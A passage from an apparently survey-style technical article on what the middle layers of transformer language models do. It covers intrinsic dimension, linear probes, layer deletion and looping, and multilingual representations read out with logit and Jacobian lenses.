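For language models, a difference in sampling is probably more important. The valley appears when researchers compare the tokens within one prompt, and most of it comes from the very large vector of the first token. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of texts, so that vector never entered their calculation. Even a large component shared by every last token would not affect the result, because adding the same vector to every point leaves the distances between them unchanged.

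The tokens of one prompt can therefore have a matrix entropy near zero while the vectors for different texts vary in dozens of ways. The peak in intrinsic dimension counts against the idea that the middle layers reduce different texts to a simpler set of vectors. But intrinsic dimension doesn't measure information either, since even on a one-dimensional curve every prompt could have its own point.

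### How the choice of words changes the estimate

Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend strongly on the sample, as Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) show in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. In Qwen3-8B, texts ending in nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than texts ending in prepositions at nearly every layer, but the sample had over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 texts per word, the texts ending in prepositions had the higher dimension. The first result therefore isn't good evidence that the model represents nouns more richly.

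The reversal occurs because the vectors for one word in different contexts form a cluster. If the sample has many texts per word, all of a point's neighbours end in the same word, and the estimate describes how context changes that word. If it has few, the neighbours include other words, and the estimate describes how words differ. With N texts, *n* different final words and neighbours up to the *k*-th, the changeover begins at

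$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

For 10,000 texts and *k* = 128, that is about 78 words. Osman and colleagues confirmed the rule at six values of *k*.

In the later layers of Qwen3-8B, the clusters started to mix. For the samples with the most different nouns, the share of neighbours ending in the same word fell from nearly 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Only samples near the changeover had a pronounced peak in the last layers. The smaller late peak in other studies may have a similar cause, but this wouldn't explain the main peak, which occurs while the clusters are still intact.

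Schulte (2026) argues in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that common estimators don't track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations. If so, the mid-layer peak in estimated dimension would still be a repeatable change in the distances between texts, but researchers couldn't treat its height as a count of independent features.

### What a linear probe measures

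Much of the remaining evidence comes from linear probes. A linear probe predicts a label y from a frozen vector h by taking weighted sums of its entries:

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Researchers train a linear probe, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of a layer's activations, on labelled examples and test it on new ones. They repeat this for each layer. The layer with the best score is the one where the probe can most easily recover the label.

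Suppose a text mentions an animal and a food, and the probe must predict whether the animal would eat the food. One coordinate of h is 1 for a carnivore and −1 for a herbivore. Another is 1 for meat and −1 for a plant. The animal eats the food when the two signs match, and no weighted sum of the two coordinates gets all four combinations right. If a later layer adds their product as a third coordinate, the probe makes no mistakes. The later vector contains no new information, because the first two coordinates determine the product.

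Probe accuracy can therefore rise through computation alone or fall because the format changes. Linear probes can also be too flexible. With 4,096 entries per vector, a probe can usually fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 training examples, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative. Even if a probe predicts a property accurately on new examples, the model may not use that property.

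### Middle layers on standard tasks

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, for uses such as search or classification. It is different from the model's input embedding. Skean and colleagues tested every layer as a source of text embeddings on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. The tasks included sorting customer queries by topic, grouping scientific papers and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

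On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% across models, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier paper on the same tasks, reports a gain of at least 2%. The smallest gains may partly reflect selection, because the best of many layers tends to beat any fixed layer by chance.

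Skean and colleagues explain the result by compression, which they think removes noise and keeps what matters. Their comparison of architectures makes that doubtful, because intermediate layers also did better in BERT, whose entropy stays high, and in Mamba, whose entropy curve is flatter. A model therefore doesn't need a deep dip in entropy to have useful middle layers. They also found that entropy and other per-layer statistics were related to task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M, but that model has only 24 layers, and quantities that change with depth will often be related.

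They also mention a simpler explanation, that the last layer becomes too specialised for its training task. This fits the three-region view better, because vectors close to the output format should suit next-token prediction at the expense of other uses. The explanation is harder to apply to four of the five image models, whose accuracy rose all the way to the last layer even though two of them had been trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

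Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks on larger decoder-only models. Performance peaked in layers 25% to 75% of the way through the model, where it was 10% to 20% better than in early or late layers.

They also compared two ways of reading answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Linear probes were most accurate at 25% to 75% of the model's depth and got worse after that. With the logit lens, accuracy in sufficiently large models stayed mostly flat until 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose sharply. Next-token prediction on Wikipedia text also kept improving through the last layer, with perplexity falling from over 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25.

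The questions were the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers used the vectors. A trained classifier could extract information relevant to the answer at an earlier layer than the unembedding could turn it into the right token, as the three-region view predicts. The logit lens favours late layers by design, so its curve alone would be weaker evidence.

The best layer depends on the use. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) selects layers for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. It looks for *high* matrix entropy among layers past the midpoint. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy peaked around layer 27 of 32.

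### A study that finds weak middle layers

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, reports nearly the opposite for embedding tasks. Its researchers asked whether vectors reflect what a text means or which words it contains. Each test used three sentences, such as these:

- **Original:** "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes"
- **Paraphrase:** "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes"
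- **Distractor:** "People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes"

A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The researchers ran about 125,000 such tests on factual statements and 4,752 on image captions. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, in original and instruction-tuned versions, and two models trained to produce text embeddings.

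Word overlap misled the models at every depth, but most often in the middle layers. When the researchers averaged all the token vectors in a sentence, success dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. When they used only the last token's vector, success levelled off in those layers or improved slowly. Models trained for embeddings were nearly perfect on the factual statements but still struggled with captions that differed only in an attribute or a relation.

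The middle layers also preserved the least information about the current token. A linear probe identified it easily in the earliest layers and least accurately around mid-depth. The probe's accuracy then partly recovered before declining again near the end. Scores on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, dipped in the middle and recovered near the top, while scores on clustering and reranking did not dip. The weak layers, at 40% to 60% of relative depth, were also where matrix entropy reached its minimum and began to recover.

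### How far the results conflict

In all of the studies, the last layer is often not the best source of text embeddings. The best layer is near the middle in some studies and near the end in others.

| | Skean and colleagues | *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT and LLM2Vec | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models |
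| Retrieval tasks | None | Three |
| How results appear | Mostly as an average over 32 tasks | Separately for each type of task |
| Best layer | Often near the middle | Usually among the last few |

The choice of tasks can't explain much of this. Outside retrieval and clustering, ten of the 12 datasets listed in the 2026 study are also among Skean and colleagues' 32. The models are a more likely cause, since the two studies have none in common. The last layers of the two models trained for embeddings have to produce good text embeddings, so their strong results are expected. But the ordinary Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models also did best in layers near the end.

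The conflict with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues could arise partly because their range is wide. A best layer at 30% or 70% of relative depth falls within their range of 25% to 75% but outside the weak region at 40% to 60%. Their finding that late layers do 10% to 20% worse is harder to reconcile with a peak in the last few layers.

Pooling, the method of turning many token vectors into one, may also matter. For its ordinary language models, the 2026 study averages all the tokens, including the first, and rescales the result to length 1. Skean and colleagues don't specify a pooling method where they describe their benchmark set-up. Write c for a massive first-token vector, S for the sum of the other tokens' vectors and T for the number of tokens. If c is much longer than S, then

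$$\frac{(c+S)/T}{\lVert (c+S)/T\rVert} \;\approx\; \frac{c+S}{\lVert c\rVert}$$

The T cancels, so comparing two texts mostly means comparing the sums of their token vectors, and these sums tend to have larger norms for longer texts. A paraphrase with more words would then be farther from the original, while a distractor that changes one word would stay close. Word overlap could therefore look more important in the layers that have a massive first token.

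This could explain why the dip was clearer with averaged vectors than with the last token. It can't be the whole explanation, because linear probes on single tokens in Gemma 3 also got worse in the middle layers at identifying a word's intended sense. Researchers would have to test the same models with and without the first token to find out how much pooling contributes.

Matrix entropy is a poor predictor of which layers are useful. The 2026 study found a similar weak region in an embedding model with bidirectional attention, even though the model's entropy stayed roughly constant with depth.

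### Two peaks in larger models

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, trained linear probes to recover progressively more abstract properties of short texts. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the probes' performance had one main peak for each property. They recovered features of a single object, such as whether an apple is edible, best in layers 2 to 7. Performance peaked in layers 8 to 12 for relations between two things, such as whether a church and an organ are related, and in layers 10 to 15 for the validity of analogies like "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken".

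These peaks suggest a gradual progression through the first half of the network, with no sharp boundary where a middle region begins. Features of single objects also became easier to read again in the last layers. Cheng and colleagues saw the same rise for specific words, which makes sense if the last layers are computing the prediction of a particular next token.

In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, representations of relations and analogies were clearest in layers 12 to 16 (about 15% to 20% of the way through the model), then faded, and became clear again in layers 25 to 33 (about 31% to 41%). The same double peak appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger model that sends each token through only some of its MLP weights.

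A middle region with a single function would more naturally produce one peak than two. But the two peaks were clearest in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, where a dip means that the layers between the peaks add less information about the relation. The residual stream may still hold what earlier layers added.

Bogdan also placed about 100 words of filler after each text and read the vector at the last word. The probes could still recover the original relation with above-chance accuracy, but from deeper layers than without the filler. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this information was strongest in the residual stream around layer 35, close to the second peak for short texts. Bogdan suggests that the model may first analyse nearby words and then build a second description of the wider context, or that the wider context may update the first description. The experiments don't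 distinguish between these two explanations.

In roughly layers 40 to 70, the attention outputs of neighbouring layers also alternated between expressing the relations strongly and weakly, and the strong layers were mostly the same across tasks. Neighbouring layers alternated in the smaller model too, but the strong layers differed from task to task. Averaging over a whole region of the network would hide these differences between adjacent layers.

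## Deleting, reordering, repeating and narrowing the middle layers

Probes and distance measurements don't change a model, so they can't show whether it needs a given layer. To test this, researchers delete, reorder or repeat the layers of a trained model, or train new models whose middle layers are random, narrow or shared.

### What deletion and swapping do

Let A and B be the functions that two neighbouring layers compute. In the normal order, the stream after both layers is

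$$h + A(h) + B\big(h+A(h)\big)$$

Deleting the first of them leaves h + B(h), in which B works from a slightly different input. Swapping the two gives

$$h + B(h) + A\big(h+B(h)\big)$$

Swapping two layers still leaves both of their additions in the residual stream, but each layer computes its addition from a changed input. If neither layer's output depends much on what the other adds, the swap changes almost nothing, whereas deleting a layer removes its whole addition.

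If the three-region view is right, these changes should do the most damage at the ends, where layers convert vectors out of the embedding's format or into the unembedding's. The middle should tolerate them only if neighbouring layers there read and write much the same format. Even then, a middle layer could do something that no other layer does.

### One layer at a time

Lad and colleagues tried both changes on every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, and changes near the two ends did most of the damage. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, as expected from the formulas if middle layers depend little on their immediate neighbours.

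Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, which shows that the later layers can't work from raw embeddings. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Some of GPT-2's first-layer heads attend to other pieces of the same word, so Lad and colleagues go too far when they write that the layer's output depends only on the current token.

The evidence that the last layers are sensitive is less consistent, since GPT-2 mostly withstands swapping its last two layers. In a similar deletion test, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity. The same paper notes that the first layer is also exceptionally important in residual networks for images, which have no token embedding. Being first may therefore matter more than being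 next to a vocabulary table.

### Why residual connections give some tolerance

In a network without residual connections, each layer replaces its input, so layers A and B together compute B(A(h)). If A is deleted, B receives a vector unlike any it received in training. In a residual network, h also passes around A unchanged, so B still gets most of its usual input.

Three layers are enough to show how much survives. If the layers were linear, the final stream would be

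$$(1+C)(1+B)(1+A)\,h = h + Ah + Bh + Ch + BAh + CAh + CBh + CBAh$$

Deleting B removes the four terms that contain it and leaves the other four, including the original h. Real layers aren't linear, so this is only a rough picture. Andreas Veit and colleagues tested the idea on image networks in 2016 and found that only those with residual connections tolerated the loss of a layer.

Lad and colleagues suggest that this design lets training form shallow sub-networks that work in parallel. The stream also grows with depth, so each later addition matters less. Any deep residual network would therefore have some tolerance, whatever its middle layers did. The difference in tolerance between the middle and the ends is better evidence for the three-region view than the tolerance itself.

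### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues used these results, together with their neuron counts and logit lens curves, to propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Deletion does severe damage, and attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning from context | Probes improve while the logit lens stays uncertain |
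| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear and the readout narrows |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Suppression neurons take over and MLP outputs get longer |

Prediction ensembling begins around the midpoint, so in this scheme the late region, where the output shapes what layers do, covers about half of the network. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues assign it only the last 15%. Deletion experiments can't show where feature engineering ends, because deleting a layer on either side of the midpoint has little effect. The evidence for that boundary comes from the logit lens and from neuron counts that use the unembedding.

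Lad and colleagues call the stages a hypothesis. They caution that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

They tested the sharpening stage by running each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating layers this way in the second half of the model made its final predictions more confident. Doing so at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. The benchmark result is more informative, because repeating a layer that already boosts the leading token could make the model more confident whether or not that token was right.

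### Rearranging the whole middle

*Transformer Layers as Painters* describes larger changes, mostly to the 32-layer version of Llama 2. The experiments left the outer layers alone and altered a band around the centre, which grew from one layer to nearly the whole model. From least to most harmful, the changes ranked roughly as follows on the median of five benchmarks:

| Change to the middle layers | Effect |
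|---|---|
| Run them in parallel and loop the result | Smallest loss |
| Run them in random order | Nearly as small |
| Run them in reverse order | Gradual loss |
| Run them in parallel once | Somewhat larger loss |
| Skip them | Larger again |
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | Quick fall to guessing |

Models did better with their middle layers shuffled or reversed than with those layers skipped, so the layers must have added something useful even in the wrong order. If they had been redundant, skipping them would not have hurt performance. *Transformer Layers as Painters* describes the middle layers as having "uniformity (but not redundancy)". Pythia-6.9B was less robust than Llama 2 or Mistral, especially to changes in order.

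In the parallel version, M layers all receive the same vector h, and the model averages their outputs:

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}F^{i}(h)$$

Feeding the result back through the same layers improved performance, and the best number of loops was roughly proportional to M. *Transformer Layers as Painters* suggests that some layers contribute only once others have prepared their input. A simpler explanation follows from the formula. Averaging divides every addition by M, so it would take about M loops to bring the total back to its normal size. Adding the outputs instead of averaging them would help distinguish the two explanations.

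The experiments also grouped layers by the cosine similarity of their vectors. In Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the "ending" group always contained one layer, while the share of layers in the "beginning" group shrank as models grew. Cosine similarity is a crude way to draw these boundaries because outlier dimensions can inflate it. If the boundaries are right, the groups don't cover the same relative depths in models of different sizes.

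### Why mathematics suffers most

Scores on GSM8K's maths problems and on ARC, a set of science exam questions, fell fastest under most of the changes. Running layers in parallel lowered scores gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, where they fell steeply. In one example, the altered Llama 2 set up the right calculations for the cost of some clothes but got the arithmetic wrong, giving $50.50 for three items at $16.50 each.

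Order should matter when one layer needs another's result. Layers running in parallel can't use each other's results, so a calculation with several dependent steps would fail even if every layer worked normally. *Transformer Layers as Painters* draws this conclusion and contrasts such calculations with "semantic" tasks, such as choosing a plausible ending for a story.

The scoring may exaggerate the contrast. A GSM8K solution runs to many tokens, and one wrong digit can ruin it. If a change to the model added a 1% chance of a ruinous error at each token, a 100-token solution would avoid such errors only 37% of the time. A multiple-choice question requires just one correct decision. Accumulated errors can't explain the decline on ARC, which is multiple choice, so layer order probably does matter more for some kinds of reasoning.

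### Repeating layers

Replacing the middle layers of Llama 2 with copies of its centre layer did far more damage than skipping them. *Transformer Layers as Painters* concludes from this that the middle layers must perform different functions. But skipping those layers also removes their functions, so the extra damage must come from the repetition itself, which undermines the paper's argument.

A second analysis in the same paper supports this explanation. The hidden states kept their usual pattern of similarity when layers were skipped, but drifted steadily apart when layers were repeated. Suppose each layer adds a vector that is perpendicular to the stream and a tenth as long. Ten mutually perpendicular additions turn the stream by about 18°, but ten identical ones turn it by 45°. Later layers then receive a vector far from any they received in training.

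Repeating a block of different layers can have the opposite effect. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues tried repeating or skipping every block of consecutive layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B (*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, September 2026). They measured accuracy on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and compared the layers' next-token distributions with one another.

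Both analyses showed boundaries near layers 6 and 25, or about 17% and 69% of the depth. Repeating or skipping a block that straddled layer 6 made accuracy collapse. Running layers 18 to 22 a second time raised accuracy without retraining. Westerhoff and colleagues describe the result as correlational and note that it comes from one model and one benchmark. A 36-layer model has 666 possible blocks, so part of the best block's gain is probably due to chance. *Transformer Layers as Painters* found that repeating layers of Llama 2 two or three times never beat the unaltered model.

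The boundary at layer 25 fits the three-region view imperfectly. Skipping layers was harmful before layer 25 and made little difference after it, whereas Lad and colleagues found that changing layers did less harm in the middle than at the end. Differences between the tests might explain this. Lad and colleagues changed one or two layers at a time and measured predictions on ordinary text. In a multiple-choice test, the model's answer may already be fixed by layer 25, and the remaining layers can then alter the probabilities without changing the choice.

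Westerhoff and colleagues also searched for a separate schedule of skipped and repeated layers for each question, in six models. Schedules that combined skips and repeats solved more questions than the standard order, and harder questions needed more repeats. But the search scored each schedule by whether it produced the correct answer, and enough attempts at a multiple-choice question will eventually produce the right option. Successful schedules were also fragile, since undoing one change usually brought the error back. In the main setup, a small network trained to choose a schedule from the question alone ranked the standard order first in every model. These results are therefore weak evidence that models have spare reasoning ability in their middle layers.

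### Redundant, or merely independent?

A model might tolerate a missing layer because other layers do the same work, or because few later layers use that layer's output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for the difference in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten GSM8K problems. They skipped one layer and measured how much each later layer's addition changed. With h̄ for the altered stream, the relative change at layer ℓ is

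$$\frac{\lVert F^{\ell}(h^{\ell}) - F^{\ell}(\bar h^{\ell})\rVert}{\lVert F^{\ell}(h^{\ell})\rVert}$$

Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, but affected the prediction at the current position about as much. The model therefore still needs its late layers, though they mostly adjust the prediction independently of one another.

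Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens predictions began to approach the final output at about the same depth. So the first half of this model prepares information that other positions can use, while most of the second half works on the next token. This is good evidence for a late region influenced by the output, but that region begins near the middle of the model.

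The case for redundancy comes from comparing models of different depths. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to every layer of the 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps. This inference goes further than the evidence, because the best match can still be poor, and anything new in the larger model would be in the part the map fails to predict.

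The average depth of the influential layers stayed the same as maths problems got harder and as questions required more reasoning steps, though they had also expected harder problems to use deeper layers. They tested only 20 examples at each level. The architecture alone can't explain this, because small transformers they trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps.

Csordás and colleagues say that spending half the layers on refining one prediction seems wasteful. They also mention work by Andrey Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on a general knowledge test. Removing those layers did harm the model's maths, so whether layers are redundant depends on the task.

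### Training only the two ends

When an experiment changes a finished model, the layers have not been trained to work with the change. Training a model with unusual middle layers from the start avoids this weakness.

In the most extreme case, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) gave every layer random weights and trained only the embedding and unembedding. With two layers and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, such models reached 100% accuracy on addition modulo 199, ten-digit addition, looking up a value in a list and checking whether parentheses balance.

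The layers stayed random, so training could only adapt the embeddings and unembedding to them. A wide random network contains many different computations, each acting on its own small set of directions. Training can choose embeddings that place the inputs in directions where the network already computes something useful, and an unembedding that reads the result. Zhong and Andreas call this "subspace selection". For modular addition, ten directions held 64% of the variance after the first layer of the random model, compared with 22% in a fully trained model. With a 16-dimensional stream, the random model got only 1.3% of these additions right.

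Modular addition required training both the embedding and the unembedding. Accuracy on new additions was 0.4% with only the unembedding trained and 1.2% with only the embedding trained. Training the embedding alone was enough for the other three tasks.

The method worked much less well when the model had to store facts. A fully trained model memorised 81% of a set of arbitrary number pairings, while a random one memorised 5%. On simple children's stories, a random model with a 512-dimensional stream had a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model with 32 dimensions. The best fully trained models reached 1.35. Using four random layers instead of two made the loss slightly worse. The middle layers therefore need little training of their own for some short algorithms but a lot for language.

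### Making the middle narrower

*Variable-Width Transformers* (June 2026) examines how much capacity the middle needs by training models whose layers get narrower up to a certain depth and then widen again. The narrowest layer, at 75% of the depth, had 30% of the ordinary width. The models had as many parameters in total as an ordinary model, so the layers at the ends had to be wider, nearly twice the ordinary width by the paper's formula.

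The residual stream has the width of the widest layer throughout. A narrow layer reads and writes only some of the stream's coordinates, and the rest stay unchanged until a wider layer can use them again.

At 500 million parameters, the researchers compared this shape with models that were widest in the middle, at the start or at the end. Their first guess had been that a wide middle would be best, but the narrow middle did consistently better. They then trained it at four sizes:

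| Parameters | Loss, constant width | Loss, narrow middle | Change in training compute | Change in average layer width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 | −3.2% | −10.0% |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 | −3.7% | −11.0% |
| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 | −2.6% | −10.5% |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 | −2.5% | −10.9% |

The researchers fitted a curve to these results and estimate that the new design could match the 2-billion-parameter baseline with 22% less compute, measured in theoretical operations. Current software suits layers of equal width, so the practical saving would be smaller until someone writes code for the new shape.

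The result suggests that width helps more at the ends than in the later middle. It doesn't show that the middle layers need little capacity in general, because the wider ends or the wider stream could account for the gain. In an earlier study, Wataru Ikeda and colleagues kept the width of the stream constant and moved only MLP neurons between layers. They found that putting more of them in the middle helped.

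One variant of the 500-million-parameter model had a true bottleneck. When its layers widened again, it put zeros in the coordinates that the narrow layers couldn't hold, so no information could bypass the middle. Its loss was 3.124, compared with 3.138 for the constant-width model and 3.099 for the version with a bypass. The bottleneck therefore did no harm relative to the constant-width model. But about two-thirds of the improvement depended on carrying information past the middle, so later layers must have some use for what the middle leaves out.

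The narrow-middle model also didn't show the constant-width model's entropy collapse, although its matrix entropy still fell in the early layers. So a model can have narrower middle layers and a shallower entropy valley. One would expect the opposite if the valley measured how little capacity the middle uses. The researchers calculated entropy over the whole stream, including coordinates that the narrow layers never touched. They also didn't separate out the first token's massive activation, so it isn't clear why the collapse disappeared.

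### Looping the middle

Another design gives the middle fewer weights and more computation. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model with two input layers (the prelude P), a block of four layers that it runs repeatedly (the core R) and two output layers (the coda C). For an input text x and r loops,

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e,\,s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

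The starting state s_0 is random noise. The core receives the prelude's output e on every loop, so it doesn't have to preserve the input in its own state. With 32 loops, the eight layers have an effective depth of 132.

Geiping and colleagues based the layout on findings like those in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, that the first and last layers are distinct and the middle ones interchangeable. They trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model with a random number of loops at each step, 32 on average, and a twin that ran the core only once. Their results included these accuracies:

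| Model | Training tokens | Science facts (SciQ) | Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without loops | 180 billion | 73% | 27% | 2% |
| 32 loops | 180 billion | 81% | 29% | 10% |
| 32 loops | 800 billion | 94% | 38% | 42% |
| Same model, 1 loop | 800 billion | 47% | 24% | 0% |

The looped model's advantage over its non-looped twin was largest in maths, where ordinary models' performance dropped most when researchers rearranged their layers. The comparison is uneven because the looped model used far more computation for the same number of parameters. Further training barely improved the looped model when it ran only one loop, so almost all of its later improvement depended on repeating the layers.

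Repeating one layer ruined Llama 2 because its layers were trained to run only once, so what each layer adds is suited to a single pass. This model depends on repetition, which works because training can make a repeated block produce states that it can take as input again. That training was difficult. In one failed run, every token's vector became the same, and in another the core learned to ignore its previous state, so more loops made no difference.

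The layout has since become common. *Parcae* (2026) calls such models "middle-looped", and *Truncate or Not?* (October 2026) uses the same three parts. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) describes a way to study shared weights while keeping the effective depth fixed at 20 layers. Its models all have two unshared layers at each end, and the 16 layers in between come from running a block of eight layers twice, four layers four times or two layers eight times.

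In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) tested a model that loops its middle layers but has separate layers at each end. With equal training compute, it matched an unlooped model about twice its size on reasoning benchmarks. So, at least for reasoning, the middle layers of an ordinary model don't all need separate weights. The result doesn't show whether the first and last layers need their own weights, which would take a comparison with a model that loops every layer.

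Looped models can also test whether position causes the stages that Lad and colleagues described. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), each pass through the repeated block goes through stages like those of an ordinary model's entire depth. A middle pass is far from both the embedding and the unembedding, so closeness to them can't be the direct cause of its stages. It could still be an indirect cause, because all the passes use the same weights, which have to work both on the first pass, which follows the prelude, and on the last, which feeds the coda.

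## What the middle layers represent

Reordering or looping the middle layers tests how much a model depends on them, but not what their vectors represent. Some of the first evidence about what they represent came from multilingual models. If the middle layers are far from both vocabulary tables, their vector for an idea might be much the same whether the prompt is in French or Chinese.

### One idea in several languages

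Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, decoded the vector at a prompt's last token into next-token probabilities at successive layers of Llama 2. They saw three phases. At first, the vector was far from every token's output vector. In the middle layers, the decoded prediction already had the correct meaning, but the English word was more probable than the word in the prompt's language. The vector moved to the region for the prompt's language only in the last phase. They called the three regions the vector passed through "input space", "concept space" and "output space", which is close to the three-region view, and concluded that the concept space is closer to English than to other languages.

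Not every model leans towards English. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 2 and BLOOM, and recorded the language of the ten highest-ranked tokens at each layer. In the middle-to-upper layers, these tokens were mostly English in Llama 2 and a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in BLOOM. Within each model, the mixture was similar whatever language the prompt was in. So languages seem to share a format that doesn't have to be English.

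A lens that ranks tokens can also make a slight lean towards one language look like a strong one. Suppose one coordinate of the stream represents bigness and another represents language. The unembedding's row for "big" is (2, 1) and its row for the French "grand" is (2, −1). A middle-layer vector of (5, 0.5) represents almost entirely bigness, but without normalisation its logits are 10.5 for "big" and 9.5 for "grand", so "big" gets 73% of the probability. The English word would rank first at every layer with a vector like this.

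Shao and colleagues compared the same question in two languages without using the unembedding, and also found that similarity between the languages was highest through the middle layers. This supports a shared format, but it can't show whether the model uses the English words that a lens finds.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers tested this by changing such words inside a running model. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced.

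If the stream at layer ℓ and position *t* changes slightly, the final stream changes at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives this change to a first approximation, with one entry for each pair of coordinates. The researchers averaged it over source positions *t*, over all positions *t′* from there onward and over 1,000 samples of text, each 128 tokens long:

$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

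The lens then replaces all the later layers with this one matrix:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_{\ell}h^{\ell})\big)$$

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is one token's "J-lens vector", the direction at layer ℓ that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text.

In the three-token model from the discussion of the logit lens, the middle vector was (6, 0, 8), and the 8 could mean "France" in a coordinate that the unembedding ignores. Suppose later layers always clear that coordinate, but copy its value into the second coordinate in only half of all contexts. The matching entry of J_ℓ is then 0.5, and the J-lens turns (6, 0, 8) into (6, 4, 0), which gives "Paris" a probability of 89%, compared with 48% under the logit lens. The J-lens estimates what a vector tends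 to make the model output, which may differ from what the model is about to output in a particular context. For example, it still gives "Paris" 89% in a context where no copying happens and the model's real output is split evenly between "Paris" and "London".

The J-lens also differs in this way from the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction. One test prompt required the model to work out that the planet was Mars before answering "red". The J-lens produced "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens gave "red" almost from the start of that range. Through most of the network, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but it was the best at finding the known intermediate concept on all six sets of test prompts.

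To test whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers swapped the amounts of two J-lens vectors in an activation and left the rest of it unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, the swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most.

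One of their examples bears on the dispute about English. They asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the middle layers' readout contained "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer, 大. When they swapped the directions for the two English words for those of "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). So the English-labelled directions do affect a Chinese answer, but they may not be specific to English. If the model has one direction for bigness in all languages, the J-lens vectors for "big" and 大 would overlap, and changing either would change the shared concept.

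The model also appears to represent language in more than one way. The researchers gave it eight passages, including one in Spanish, and swapped the vector for each passage's language with that of another language. With "Spanish" swapped for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so something other than the J-lens vector for "Spanish" must keep the text in Spanish.

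### A band from 38% to 92% of the depth

The J-lens gives readable results only at some depths. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* places the readable band between "L38" and "L92". These labels are percentages of the model's depth, not layer numbers. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so neighbouring measurements are about four percentage points apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also describes the band as about 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

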